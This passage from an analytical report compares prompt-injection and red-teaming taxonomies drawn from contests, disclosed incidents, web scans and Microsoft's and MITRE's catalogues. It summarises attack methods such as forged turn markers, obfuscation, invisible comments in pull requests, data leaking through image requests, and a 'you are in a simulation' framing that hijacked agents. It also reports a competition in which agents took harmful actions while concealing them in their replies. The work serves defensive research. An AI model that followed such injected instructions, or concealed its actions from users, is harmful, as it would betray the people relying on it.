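*Guarding the Guardrails* more openly combines earlier literature with a contest. The researchers took its seven attack families from previous papers and refined them after watching 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack a small Italian-English model. Each student had two hours for assigned tasks, such as eliciting gender bias or a hidden word. The students held 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 185 (13.6%).

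Impersonation and fiction, the students' favorite family, succeeded in 15.1% of the conversations that used it. "Data poisoning", which here means steering a conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradual escalation, had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2% of 198 conversations. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Attacks that relied on pre-optimized strings, which the researchers labeled separately, succeeded more often than any family, with 12 successes in 51 conversations (23.5%). The students had neither the time nor the equipment to develop such strings, so they could only reuse published ones. Someone who read only the family names would miss the most successful kind of attack.

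### LLMail-Inject

Contestants in LLMail-Inject faced working defenses. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a contest, run mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant. They had to make it send another email with specified content to a specified address, and at the hardest level that content was a confidential profit forecast. The assistant ran on Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, behind one of four defenses or all of them together:

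- Spotlighting, which marks emails as untrusted text.
- A text classifier that looks for injections.
- A language model acting as a judge.
- TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it has drifted from the user's task.

Participants knew how the defenses worked and got feedback on every attempt. They made 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 distinct prompts. The organizers recorded what the assistant did even when a defense detected the attack. The table gives rounded figures for the first and larger phase, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

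| Result | Attacks not detected | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address and content were both correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Only the 3,000 undetected attacks in the last row counted as successes, or 0.8% of about 371,000 submissions. About seven times as many attacks controlled the assistant but were detected, which suggests that contestants made their attacks somewhat less forceful to avoid detection. Part of the gap may come from spotlighting, which discourages the model from obeying an email but doesn't detect anything. Either way, a taxonomy of the 3,000 successes would probably emphasize disguise more than one based on all 24,400 attacks that controlled the assistant.

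For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. GPT-5.4 later read the successful attacks from this phase in batches of ten and revised a list of techniques as it went, ending with 12 families. The researchers also grouped the contest's prompts by wording. One program made 500 clusters, while another made 198 and left 92,615 prompts unassigned. The number of categories therefore depends heavily on the method.

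Attacks from the contest revealed weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks had missed. MetaSecAlign's attack success rate was below 5% on benchmarks such as AgentDojo but 32% on replayed contest attacks. GPT-5's rate rose from at most 0.2% on agent benchmarks to 22.8% on contest attacks. The tasks differ, so the source of the attacks may not explain the whole increase. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 use the 12 attack families to write 500 new prompts, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Measuring how much the families helped would require comparing these prompts with ones written without them.

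The contests' success rates are hard to compare, because each organizer counted something different:

| Contest | Participants | Target | Success rate | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | More than 2,800 | Three models with simple tasks | 7.7% of practice prompts, 83.2% of prompts entered for scoring | 29 |
| Student challenge | 48 | One small model | 13.6% of conversations | 7 |
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | One email assistant, two models | 0.8% of first-phase submissions | 12 |
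| Agent competition | 464 | 13 models in 41 scenarios | 3.2% of attempts | 27 |

HackAPrompt's two rates differ so much because contestants practiced first and then mostly entered prompts that had already worked.

### Benchmark templates and contest attacks compared

Researchers can compare benchmarks and contests only if they label both with the same scheme. Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas to label 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks, which they call curated, and a random sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The table gives the percentage of templates that use each class. The middle column, calculated from their published figures, leaves out ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the curated templates.

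| Class | Curated | Curated without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 35 | 32 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 9 | 69 |
| Social engineering | 29 | 52 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 8 | 15 | 12 |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers favor the classes that benchmarks undersample. The difference is large for structural spoofing and obfuscation, with or without ASB. For social engineering, it shrinks from 38 points to about 15 when ASB is excluded, so much of that gap came from ASB, which contains no social engineering.

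The table is not a reliable comparison of defenders with outsiders, because the contestants were trying to get past live defenses and so had a reason to disguise their text that someone writing benchmark templates may not have had. The sample also pools all the defenses, so it doesn't show whether obfuscation was common against all of them or mainly against the text classifier. The top teams often forged the special markers that separate conversation turns. The organizers began removing such markers only in the second phase, so structural spoofing might well be less common in a sample from that phase.

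A contest's setting also affects which attacks people submit. Someone who writes an email to get another email sent will naturally pose as a colleague in a hurry, which is social engineering. Assigning the reader a persona would be odd in an office email. A contest about a storytelling chatbot might produce more personas and less social engineering.

The 4,000 templates are also a sample of everything the contestants tried, most of which failed, so the 69% for obfuscation measures how common it was, not how often it worked. Benchmark designers, by contrast, sometimes choose a wording because it has already worked, as AgentDojo did.

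The two groups of authors were not clearly separate, either. Academics as well as companies wrote the benchmarks, and Microsoft chose the contest's goal and defenses. Some prize-winning contestants co-wrote the paper, whose authors include staff of the security companies Trend Micro, SK Shieldus and HiddenLayer. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have to give defenders and outsiders the same target, defenses, feedback and time, then compare what they wrote.

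The low figure for scenario framing shows the risk of replacing benchmarks with a single contest. The four agent benchmarks lacked this class, and LLMail-Inject contestants seldom used it. In the later agent competition, however, the attack that worked most widely was to tell the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. One participant submitted nearly identical versions of this attack that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

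### How contest rules shape the results

Organizers choose the goal, and contestants have little reason to pursue any other. Schulhoff and colleagues listed six aims an attacker might have, including wasting an application's tokens and denying service to other users, but HackAPrompt didn't directly test either. LLMail-Inject rewarded only unauthorized emails. A red team that switched from the six benchmarks in Iyer and colleagues' audit to these two contests would still have no test of service disruption.

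The success test also affects which attacks enter the record. In the agent competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its visible reply passed the judges' other criteria, chiefly concealment, in about 53% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives the reported ASR:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

Without the second requirement, the rate would have been nearly twice as high, and some blunter attacks would have counted. Dziemian and colleagues also asked vendors to turn off their filters, so these contestants had less reason to disguise their text than those in LLMail-Inject. Developers also influenced the goals. Anthropic proposed the competition, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were among the companies that helped design the scenarios.

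Prizes encourage people to repeat what works. The leading Tensor Trust players reused attacks on weaker accounts until the organizers added restrictions, such as a ban on vowels. That rule forced more variety, but of a kind few real attackers would need. LLMail-Inject's blocklist was more realistic, because a company that discovers an attack will probably try to block similar ones.

Repeated uses of the same strategy distort any count of categories. Dziemian and colleagues left these repeats in their data because they saw no clearly right way to remove them. Abdelnabi and colleagues reduced the problem by counting each team once per level. On the profit-forecast task with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier and 17% beat all the defenses together. A taxonomy could likewise report how many people independently thought of a technique.

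Contestants are probably closer to hobbyists and security researchers than to criminals. They compete for modest prizes and face no penalty for failed attempts. LLMail-Inject teams that eventually beat the text classifier averaged 89 submissions before their first success at a level, and teams that beat the language model judge averaged 506. A criminal who sent 500 emails to one company's assistant would run a serious risk of being noticed. Participants in the agent competition could also read the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would first have to find out what that action was. Contests may therefore produce many attacks that depend on patience or inside knowledge, and few that would work for a criminal on the first try.

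### When the model's documentation sets the scope

At DEF CON in August 2024, the judging rules of a contest reintroduced the defender's idea of a flaw. The AI Village, a group that runs AI events there, invited people to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. Representatives of OLMo's safety program sat on the panel that judged the reports.

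AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The judges took that intent from OLMo's model card, a public document describing what the model should do. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, they mainly assessed whether a report showed a violation of this card. A report that contradicted a published evaluation needed stronger proof than one about behavior no evaluation had covered.

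These rules had some advantages for finding blind spots because they encouraged people to look where nobody had tested. The organizers also kept the card short and filled it with claims they knew the model couldn't meet, which gave participants plenty to disprove. Shea-Blymyer's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* described the task as finding flaws the card did not capture.

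The same rules could exclude many attacks if a company promised less on its card. Suppose the pharmacy promised on its card only that its assistant would never explain how to misuse a medicine. If a contestant planted a product review that made the assistant promote one brand, the attack would break no promise on the card, and the judges could reject the report.

The judges returned most reports at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that a report demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. The judges had good reason to require this, because even if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a person guessing at random will find a failure after 100 attempts on average, so one bad reply is little evidence of where the model is weak.

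After half a day of judging, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for single prompts. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the panel paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then stopped accepting jailbreaks for them. One security engineer responded by collecting broader evidence and eventually earned $2,350. A taxonomy compiled from the paid reports would underrepresent single-prompt jailbreaks, because the panel rejected later ones even when they worked.

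The participants also narrowed the exercise, because the vast majority of their reports concerned OLMo's filtering of harmful content, although the card presented the model as suitable for all common uses of a language model. While reviewing the reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had connected OLMo to its safety filter, WildGuard, more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this setting, directly or indirectly. Someone who sorted them by wording could have created a dozen jailbreak categories that all depended on it.

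## Categories drawn from incidents and field work

Real attackers choose their own goals rather than pursuing ones that contest organizers set in advance, so records of attacks on deployed systems ought to include categories that neither developers nor organizers thought of. An incident-derived taxonomy can still miss some of these attacks, because each one goes through several people before it becomes a category and can be left out at any stage.

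### From an event to a category

Suppose attackers exploit the online pharmacy's assistant in two ways, 100 times each. Some customers get it to write abusive replies, and some sellers plant product reviews that make it recommend their brands. Either attack becomes a category only after four steps:

1. Someone notices it. The pharmacy's staff notice 80 of the abusive replies but only 4 of the slanted recommendations, which look like ordinary answers.
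2. Someone discloses it. The pharmacy prefers to fix problems quietly and reports half of what it notices, 40 abusive replies and 2 recommendations.
3. An editor records it. The editor of an incident database accepts half of the reports, 20 and 1, and rejects the others as duplicates or as too thinly documented.
4. A coder labels it. The coder creates a category for the 20 abusive replies and files the single recommendation under "other".

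The two attacks were equally common, yet one has its own category and the other has none.

Records of real attacks have similar gaps. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes attackers who introduce misleading material early in a session to bias an agent's later steps. No single step looks abnormal, and most of the systems the company's red team tested could not analyze a whole session, so their operators would probably never have noticed the attack. Disclosure can also be incomplete. When one researcher reported a way to steal files through Anthropic's Claude in October 2025, he withheld the text of the attack. Damianakis and Psounis could describe the wording in detail only for a variant that a security company disclosed in January 2026.

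The rules coders use to classify attacks also affect the counts. In PIAtlas, an instruction hidden in a web page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display, counts as delivery and gets no class for being hidden, while an instruction written in invisible characters counts as obfuscation. A person reading the page would see neither instruction, but only the second adds to the obfuscation count.

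### Thirteen disclosed incidents

Damianakis and Psounis analyzed thirteen named incidents, disclosed between August 2024 and April 2026, and separated the wording of each attack from its delivery. All thirteen attacks used instruction manipulation, so the table lists only the other PIAtlas classes. Several incidents involve GitHub, where programmers share code, discuss problems as "issues" and propose changes as "pull requests".

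| Disclosed | Product | Other classes | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Slack AI | Structural spoofing | Message in a public channel |
| Oct 2024 | Claude, operating a computer | Obfuscation, scenario framing | PDF that the agent opens |
| Jun 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Social engineering | Email that Copilot retrieves by itself |
| Aug 2025 | Perplexity's Comet browser | None | Text behind a spoiler tag on Reddit |
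| Aug 2025 | GitHub Copilot | None, or obfuscation in a variant | Comment in source code |
| Oct 2025 | GitHub Copilot Chat | Output coercion | Invisible comment in a pull request |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | Structural spoofing | The browser's address bar |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser | None | Visible text on a web page |
| Oct 2025 | Claude, analyzing files | None, or structural spoofing in a variant | Document that the user asks about |
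| Feb 2026 | OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Structural spoofing | Web page |
| Feb 2026 | GitHub Copilot in Codespaces | Output coercion | Invisible comment in an issue |
| Mar 2026 | Claude's website | Structural spoofing, social engineering | Link that adds unseen text to the chat box |
| Apr 2026 | Three coding agents | Structural spoofing, scenario framing | Pull requests and issues |

No attack needed more than three classes, and four, excluding variants, needed only instruction manipulation. In many attacks, the ingenuity was in the delivery. The attacker in the Comet case wrote a plain instruction and put it where the browser's agent would read it but a person would not. Getting the stolen data out also took some invention. In the first GitHub Copilot Chat case, the data left one character at a time through image requests.

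Because PIAtlas leaves out delivery, a red team could try all 34 of its techniques in a chat box without testing what made many of these attacks possible. The matrix by Iyer and colleagues would help only a little, since it has a single column for injections from outside data. To find attacks like these, testers also need a list of the places where a system reads text and the routes by which data can leave it.

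In their use of obfuscation and structural spoofing, the incidents look more like the benchmarks than the LLMail-Inject contest. Obfuscation appears in one of the thirteen incidents (8%), or two if the variant is counted, compared with 5% in benchmark templates and 69% in the contest. Structural spoofing appears in five incidents (38%), compared with 35% in the benchmarks and 76% in the contest.

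Thirteen cases are too few to settle the matter, and how people found them may explain the pattern. All thirteen came from researchers' disclosures, so they show what works on products in use but not what criminals do. A researcher needs only one working attack to report a flaw, and has little reason to disguise the wording if a plain instruction works when hidden in the right place. LLMail-Inject contestants, by contrast, couldn't choose where to hide their instructions and had to get past a text classifier. Damianakis and Psounis also acknowledge that the set is biased toward systems connected to tools, so they advise against dropping the rarer classes from benchmarks.

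### Injections on the open web

Researchers can also search for attacks instead of waiting for reports. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scanned 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 27,860 matches. After removing tutorials, news stories and other harmless uses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan for internet-facing servers, brought the total to 15,387.

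Site operators had placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Visitors had placed 2%, for example in forum comments, and most of the rest were in third-party content such as job postings. On the open web, the author is more often an owner who objects to AI systems reading the site, whereas lists of injection attacks usually assume an outsider who plants text in someone else's page or message. The online pharmacy might add an injection to stop competitors from copying its prices, which could also disrupt a customer's shopping agent.

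Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar injections and had two researchers label each group's purposes. One injection can have several.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
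| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Disruption is the most common purpose here, but none of the six benchmarks in Iyer and colleagues' audit tested that category. The category only partly matches these injections, because most of them are instructions to produce nonsense, such as random numbers, which spoils one answer without making the model slow or expensive for other users. One common template, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, comes closer. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but many of these site owners may have wanted only to keep scrapers away, which isn't always clear from the text alone.

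Theft is nearly absent from the scan, but at least six of the thirteen disclosed incidents involved stealing data or credentials. Both records are selective. Someone who wants a particular company's secrets would send an email or post in a channel that the company's assistant reads, and neither would appear in a public archive. A researcher who wants a vendor to take a flaw seriously has good reason to demonstrate theft. A taxonomy that ranked goals by frequency would put theft last if its makers used the web scan and near the top if they used the disclosures.

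Template rankings also depend on whether one counts injections or hosts. The second most common template by number of injections, which asks for a story, appears in 1,463 injections but on only two hosts. The endless repetition template appears in 1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts. If each host reflects a separate decision to use an injection, the repetition template is about 500 times as popular as the story template, though one person or company could control many hosts.

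Most of the injections do little harm. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them, presenting each page in four formats, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the page had been reduced to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML code. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers, and the HTML often shows that text is hidden, but converting the page to plain text removes that clue. The comparison is slightly biased against plain text because about a fifth of the HTML trials failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. Even so, an operator's choice of format probably affects the risk, and a taxonomy based on wording doesn't capture that choice.

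#### What a keyword search can find

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task directly, but they had searched largely for phrases of that sort. They collected these phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, written mostly by people who study or defend AI systems, and then varied them. The resulting list determined which incidents they could find. An injection phrased as a routine office request, like EchoLeak, would probably not match, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how often attackers use subtler wording.

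Google used a similar method in a study published in April 2026. It searched several editions of Common Crawl for popular injection phrases, had its Gemini model sort the matches by intent, and had people check the results. It mostly found pranks, instructions for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

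That figure is weaker evidence of a growing threat than it sounds. Google gave no counts, so the rise could represent a few dozen pages or thousands. The archive's monthly editions vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for their size. The search also wouldn't have detected a shift toward new wordings. Google saw few advanced attacks and no widespread use of the data-stealing methods that researchers had published in 2025, though it expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

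### Misuse without a technical attack

Incident records also include harmful uses of AI in which nobody attacks the AI system. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy from earlier literature and 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The six researchers, three of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to know what people did with AI tools. They considered existing collections, such as the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, too broad because these focus on the resulting harm.

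In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used capabilities available to any user of the tools, such as imitating a voice or producing text in bulk. Impersonation was the most common tactic. In one case, an employee sent $25 million to scammers who had used AI to pose as colleagues on a video call. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), make money from products or services (21%) and commit fraud (18%).

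Attacks on AI systems themselves appear 30 times in the researchers' table of tactics and goals, and in 28 of those the goal was research. The dataset's 11 prompt injections and 4 jailbreaks were all research demonstrations. The two real-world cases involved a tool that artists use to corrupt the training data of models that copy their work, and a chatbot that its makers offered without the usual restrictions.

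By this record, a red team that tests only jailbreaks and injections covers almost none of the misuse that journalists saw. Testers also need a category for people who simply ask the model for what they want, as in the Italian student challenge. OWASP's contributors have ranked prompt injection first in every edition of their top ten since 2023. This is compatible with the journalists' findings, because OWASP ranks risks to applications and the misuse cases mostly harmed people outside them. But a company that used only OWASP's list would spend its testing budget very differently from one that used only the misuse cases.

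The figure of nine in ten is probably too high. A journalist who reports on a scam email can see the email but not the conversation that produced it, so a scammer who used a jailbreak to write it would count as an ordinary user. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may be happening without publicity. Their cases also date from before agents were common. The first of the thirteen incidents above came to light in August 2024, five months after their period ended. In March 2024, a taxonomy built only from their incidents would have had no real-world case of prompt injection.

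### Microsoft's list before and after a year of testing

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures allows a more direct comparison, because the same company wrote it mostly from foresight and then revised it after a year of field work. Microsoft had already published an early catalogue of machine learning failures in 2019 and worked with MITRE and 11 other organizations the following year on the matrix that became ATLAS.

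Bryan, Severi and colleagues began work on the April 2025 version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by interviewing outside practitioners who were building agents. They then consulted teams across the company, reviewed code and threat models, and tested some existing systems. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes, 10 that they considered unique to agents and 17 that they thought agents made worse.

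The team already had considerable field experience, though mostly with simpler systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. They found that basic handwritten attacks often worked as well as or better than computer-optimized ones. They cite a study of phishing pages that had fooled an automated detector, in which attackers had mostly cropped, masked or stretched logos. They also advise red teams to start from the harm an attacker could cause and work backward to the method, which is the opposite of working through a list of techniques.

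In June 2026, Microsoft added seven categories to its taxonomy. The table compares them with the first version. The classification in the last column is an inference from the definitions in both versions, and Microsoft doesn't use it.

| Category added in 2026 | Closest category in 2025 | Did it need new technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise, through tools or plugins from outside | Tool compromise | Largely, because public collections of agent tools had only begun to spread |
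| Abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools | Tool compromise | Yes, widespread use of the standard |
| Visual attacks on agents that operate a computer | Prompt injection from outside data | Only in part |
| Goal hijacking, which redirects an agent without taking it over | Agent compromise | No |
| Trust escalation, in which one agent claims false permissions to another | Agent impersonation | No |
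| Session contamination, which biases later steps | Memory poisoning | No |
| Disclosure of an agent's tools and internal design | None | No |

Visual attacks are the hardest to place. Microsoft says that the first version had no meaningful precedent for them and that agents that operate computers have since moved from research into production. But a security company had disclosed an attack on Claude's computer-operating feature in October 2024, six months before the first version. Microsoft's red team had also seen a model refuse typed requests but comply when the same kind of request appeared in an image. Microsoft could have included the category in the first version, though it would have had little evidence of how much the category mattered.

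Four of the seven new categories could have been in the first version, but it already covered some of them under broader categories. A tester in 2025 could have filed goal hijacking under agent compromise and trust escalation under agent impersonation, so Microsoft mainly gave these two attacks more precise names. Session contamination fit the existing categories less well, because the closest one, memory poisoning, concerned instructions stored for later use.

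The first version of the taxonomy had no category for disclosure of an agent's design, apparently because Bryan and colleagues left out failures that ordinary language models already had unless agents added something new. A leaked system prompt is mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, but Microsoft later found that in an agent it can reveal the names of tools and the conditions for approval. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers could often get just by asking.

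The field work also changed the importance of existing categories. The first version already listed failures of human approval, the weakness Microsoft's testers went on to exploit most consistently. It also called injection from outside data potentially the most significant failure mode, and a year of testing supported this, since injection remained the most reliable way in. Microsoft says the tests also contradicted some predictions, but its announcement doesn't name them or mention removing any category. It describes frequencies only in words such as "high", so outsiders can't check the ranking.

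A defender wrote both versions, so a different viewpoint can't explain the additions. Microsoft's testers discovered some of these failures by attacking working systems, and others arose from products that were barely in use in 2025. Whether an addition counts as new also depends on what the taxonomy classifies by. Damianakis and Psounis regard poisoned MCP tools and injections passed between agents as new routes for familiar kinds of text, so they would add neither as a class. A red team that used only PIAtlas would not have needed to update its list, and might not have tested the new routes.

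### Attacks with no history

Microsoft's testers carried out the attacks themselves, so they could find failures that no victim had noticed. People who work only from public reports can't do this, and MITRE's ATT&CK has the same bias toward attacks that someone noticed. People who rely on reports can correct for some distortions, for example by counting each host or attacker once, but they can't estimate how many attacks nobody detected.

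Severe cases are also more likely to enter the record. Marchal and colleagues note that the press may pay less attention to harm that is harder to notice. Security researchers look for flaws in products that can send data or run code. An assistant that only answers questions, like the pharmacy's, will seldom appear in a named incident, even if sellers have been influencing its recommendations for months. The absence of similar cases therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

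New products have no incident record. OpenClaw came out in January 2026 and, according to Microsoft, gave rise to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. An audit shortly afterward identified 512 vulnerabilities, and people soon found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, some of them password stealers disguised as trading bots. A taxonomy based on incidents up to December 2025 would have contained nothing about OpenClaw, and its users needed guidance before anyone could compile a record. Microsoft's list of the ways an agent could fail had included malicious functions in April 2025, nine months before OpenClaw's release.

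## What MITRE ATT&amp;CK teaches about counting techniques

Ordinary computer security has a much longer record of attacks than AI does. Since 2013, MITRE has maintained ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do to computer networks. Its editors are defenders who work mostly from reports of real attacks, so ATT&CK is a good test of whether observing attackers fills the gaps in a defender's list. Many companies count the ATT&CK techniques they can detect and treat the total as a measure of security, which has caused problems that AI red teams could easily repeat.

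### A list that began as an exercise

ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. The guide *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018; revised 2020) traces the catalogue to the Fort Meade Experiment, a research project that began in 2010 on part of MITRE's own corporate network. One team imitated known groups of attackers and another tried to detect them. Both needed the same list of behaviors, the first to plan its attacks and the second to measure its progress. MITRE researchers wrote the first version in September 2013 and published the catalogue in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

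A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as keeping access to a computer over time (persistence). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as scheduling a task to run automatically. A procedure is exactly how a particular group carried out the technique, including the tool and the command. MITRE later added sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique. The April 2026 edition for company networks has 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to the security vendor SCYTHE.

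For the exercise, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken in, and they focused on Windows. The first version of the list therefore left out other operating systems and what attackers do before a break-in, such as looking up a company's employees. MITRE later added Linux, macOS and attackers' preparations. The researchers chose the original scope deliberately, but a team that treated the 2013 list as complete would have had large gaps in its coverage.

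### The rules for adding a technique

MITRE's editors want evidence that attackers use a technique. Most of it comes from public reports about well-organized groups that stay in a network for a long time. But victims don't publicly report the vast majority of incidents, so the editors also accept weaker evidence, such as private reports about a publicly known technique, or signs that attackers are probably using an unreported one (Strom et al.). They even include techniques from published red team research that attackers aren't known to have used, if these seem useful and likely to spread, so ATT&CK isn't purely a record of observed attacks.

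The editors then decide whether a behavior deserves its own technique or is a variation of an existing one. They compare what it achieves, how it works, who uses it, and how defenders would detect and prevent it. PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, got its own technique partly because it has separate logs and defenses. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, is a variation within a broader technique for exploiting public-facing software, partly because defenders detect and prevent its many forms in much the same way. A red team could therefore mark the broader technique as tested without trying SQL injection.

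These questions resemble PIAtlas's rule that a new class must have its own defensive measure. But ATT&CK's editors can add a technique that nobody knows how to detect or prevent, and note this in the entry. The online pharmacy's engineers listed only ways around their three protections, so their list had no place for such an attack.

### How a vocabulary became a score

Strom and colleagues suggested many uses for ATT&CK, including planning red team exercises, finding gaps in a company's defenses and comparing security products before buying one. People need something to count for the last two, so they usually make a heatmap, a chart that colors a technique green if at least one of their detection rules addresses it. A detection rule is a search that raises an alert when activity on a computer matches a suspicious pattern.

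Coverage in this field usually means the share of techniques that have a detection rule, so it measures what a defender claims to detect rather than what testers tried.

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had installed. They also found 19 vendors that used it in advertising. A company that assesses cyber risk told them its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". In its guidance, MITRE itself warns against treating the catalogue as a bingo card.

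A change to the taxonomy can also change a product's coverage score, even if the product stays the same. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's editors split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. If a product had rules for every tactic but its Defense Evasion rules dealt only with hiding, it would have covered 14 of 14 tactics before the split and 14 of 15 afterward.

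### What four sets of rules cover

Virkud and colleagues examined the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They also examined Sigma, a public collection of rules from hundreds of contributors. The version of ATT&CK they used had 191 techniques. The table's last column counts only rules that their makers rated high or critical. The makers rate different things, such as risk or severity, so its figures aren't strictly comparable.

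| Rule set | Rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage | Coverage by highly rated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% |

About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage depends on rules that the companies consider less important. For example, one Splunk rule flags any use of curl or wget, two common programs for downloading files. Splunk gives it a risk score of 1 out of 100 because administrators use these programs all the time, but the rule alone would still be enough to count one technique as covered.

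The count also doesn't reflect how many rules each technique has. Carbon Black has 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted Windows programs. Other techniques have only one rule, but each technique adds the same amount to the score.

#### Techniques that no product covers

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques (28%). Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why. The table shows the most common reasons, and some techniques have more than one.

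| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known detection methods work poorly | 21 | Malware that runs only in its intended environment |
| The target is not an ordinary company computer | 13 | Taking over cloud servers |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's advice on detection is vague | 9 | Copying data from a store of device settings |
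| The activity happens on someone else's platform | 8 | Researching a company on social media |

In most of these cases, a vendor could raise its score only by adding rules that would produce many false alarms or by monitoring activity that its product has no access to. Virkud and colleagues conclude that many techniques are difficult or impossible to turn into effective rules, so 100% coverage would be a bad goal. Still, some kind of rule is possible for some of the 53. Sigma covers 151 techniques, 13 more than the three commercial products combined, so it must have rules for at least 13 techniques that they don't cover. Sigma's contributors may tolerate more false alarms.

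ATT&CK, which defenders built, listed dozens of techniques that three major products made no attempt to detect. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that defenders list only the attacks they can stop. A red team working from ATT&CK itself would avoid the gaps that a company would inherit by using its product's rules as its list of attacks.

#### Different labels for the same threat

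Virkud and colleagues also compared how the three products label the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as malware, software flaws or groups of attackers, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products shared any technique label. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

Part of this disagreement is harmless. One company may write a rule for an attack group's phishing emails while another writes one for the same group's malware. But the researchers also found different labels on rules that detect nearly identical behavior. Elastic and Splunk both look for unusual uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels this as communication between the attacker and the infected computer, while Splunk labels it as data theft. An analyst's conclusion about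 what the intruder wanted could therefore depend on which product raised the alert.

MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might be a good thing, since one action can reasonably fit several techniques. The researchers accept this when experienced people use ATT&CK to explain an attack. Varied labels are a bigger problem for anyone comparing scores, because two products could detect the same behavior and get credit for different techniques.

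The two experts who labeled AI attacks for the Palo Alto Networks study agreed far more often, but they worked on the same project and used the same definitions. Vendors that label their own products separately would probably agree less.

### One rule and eight ways around it

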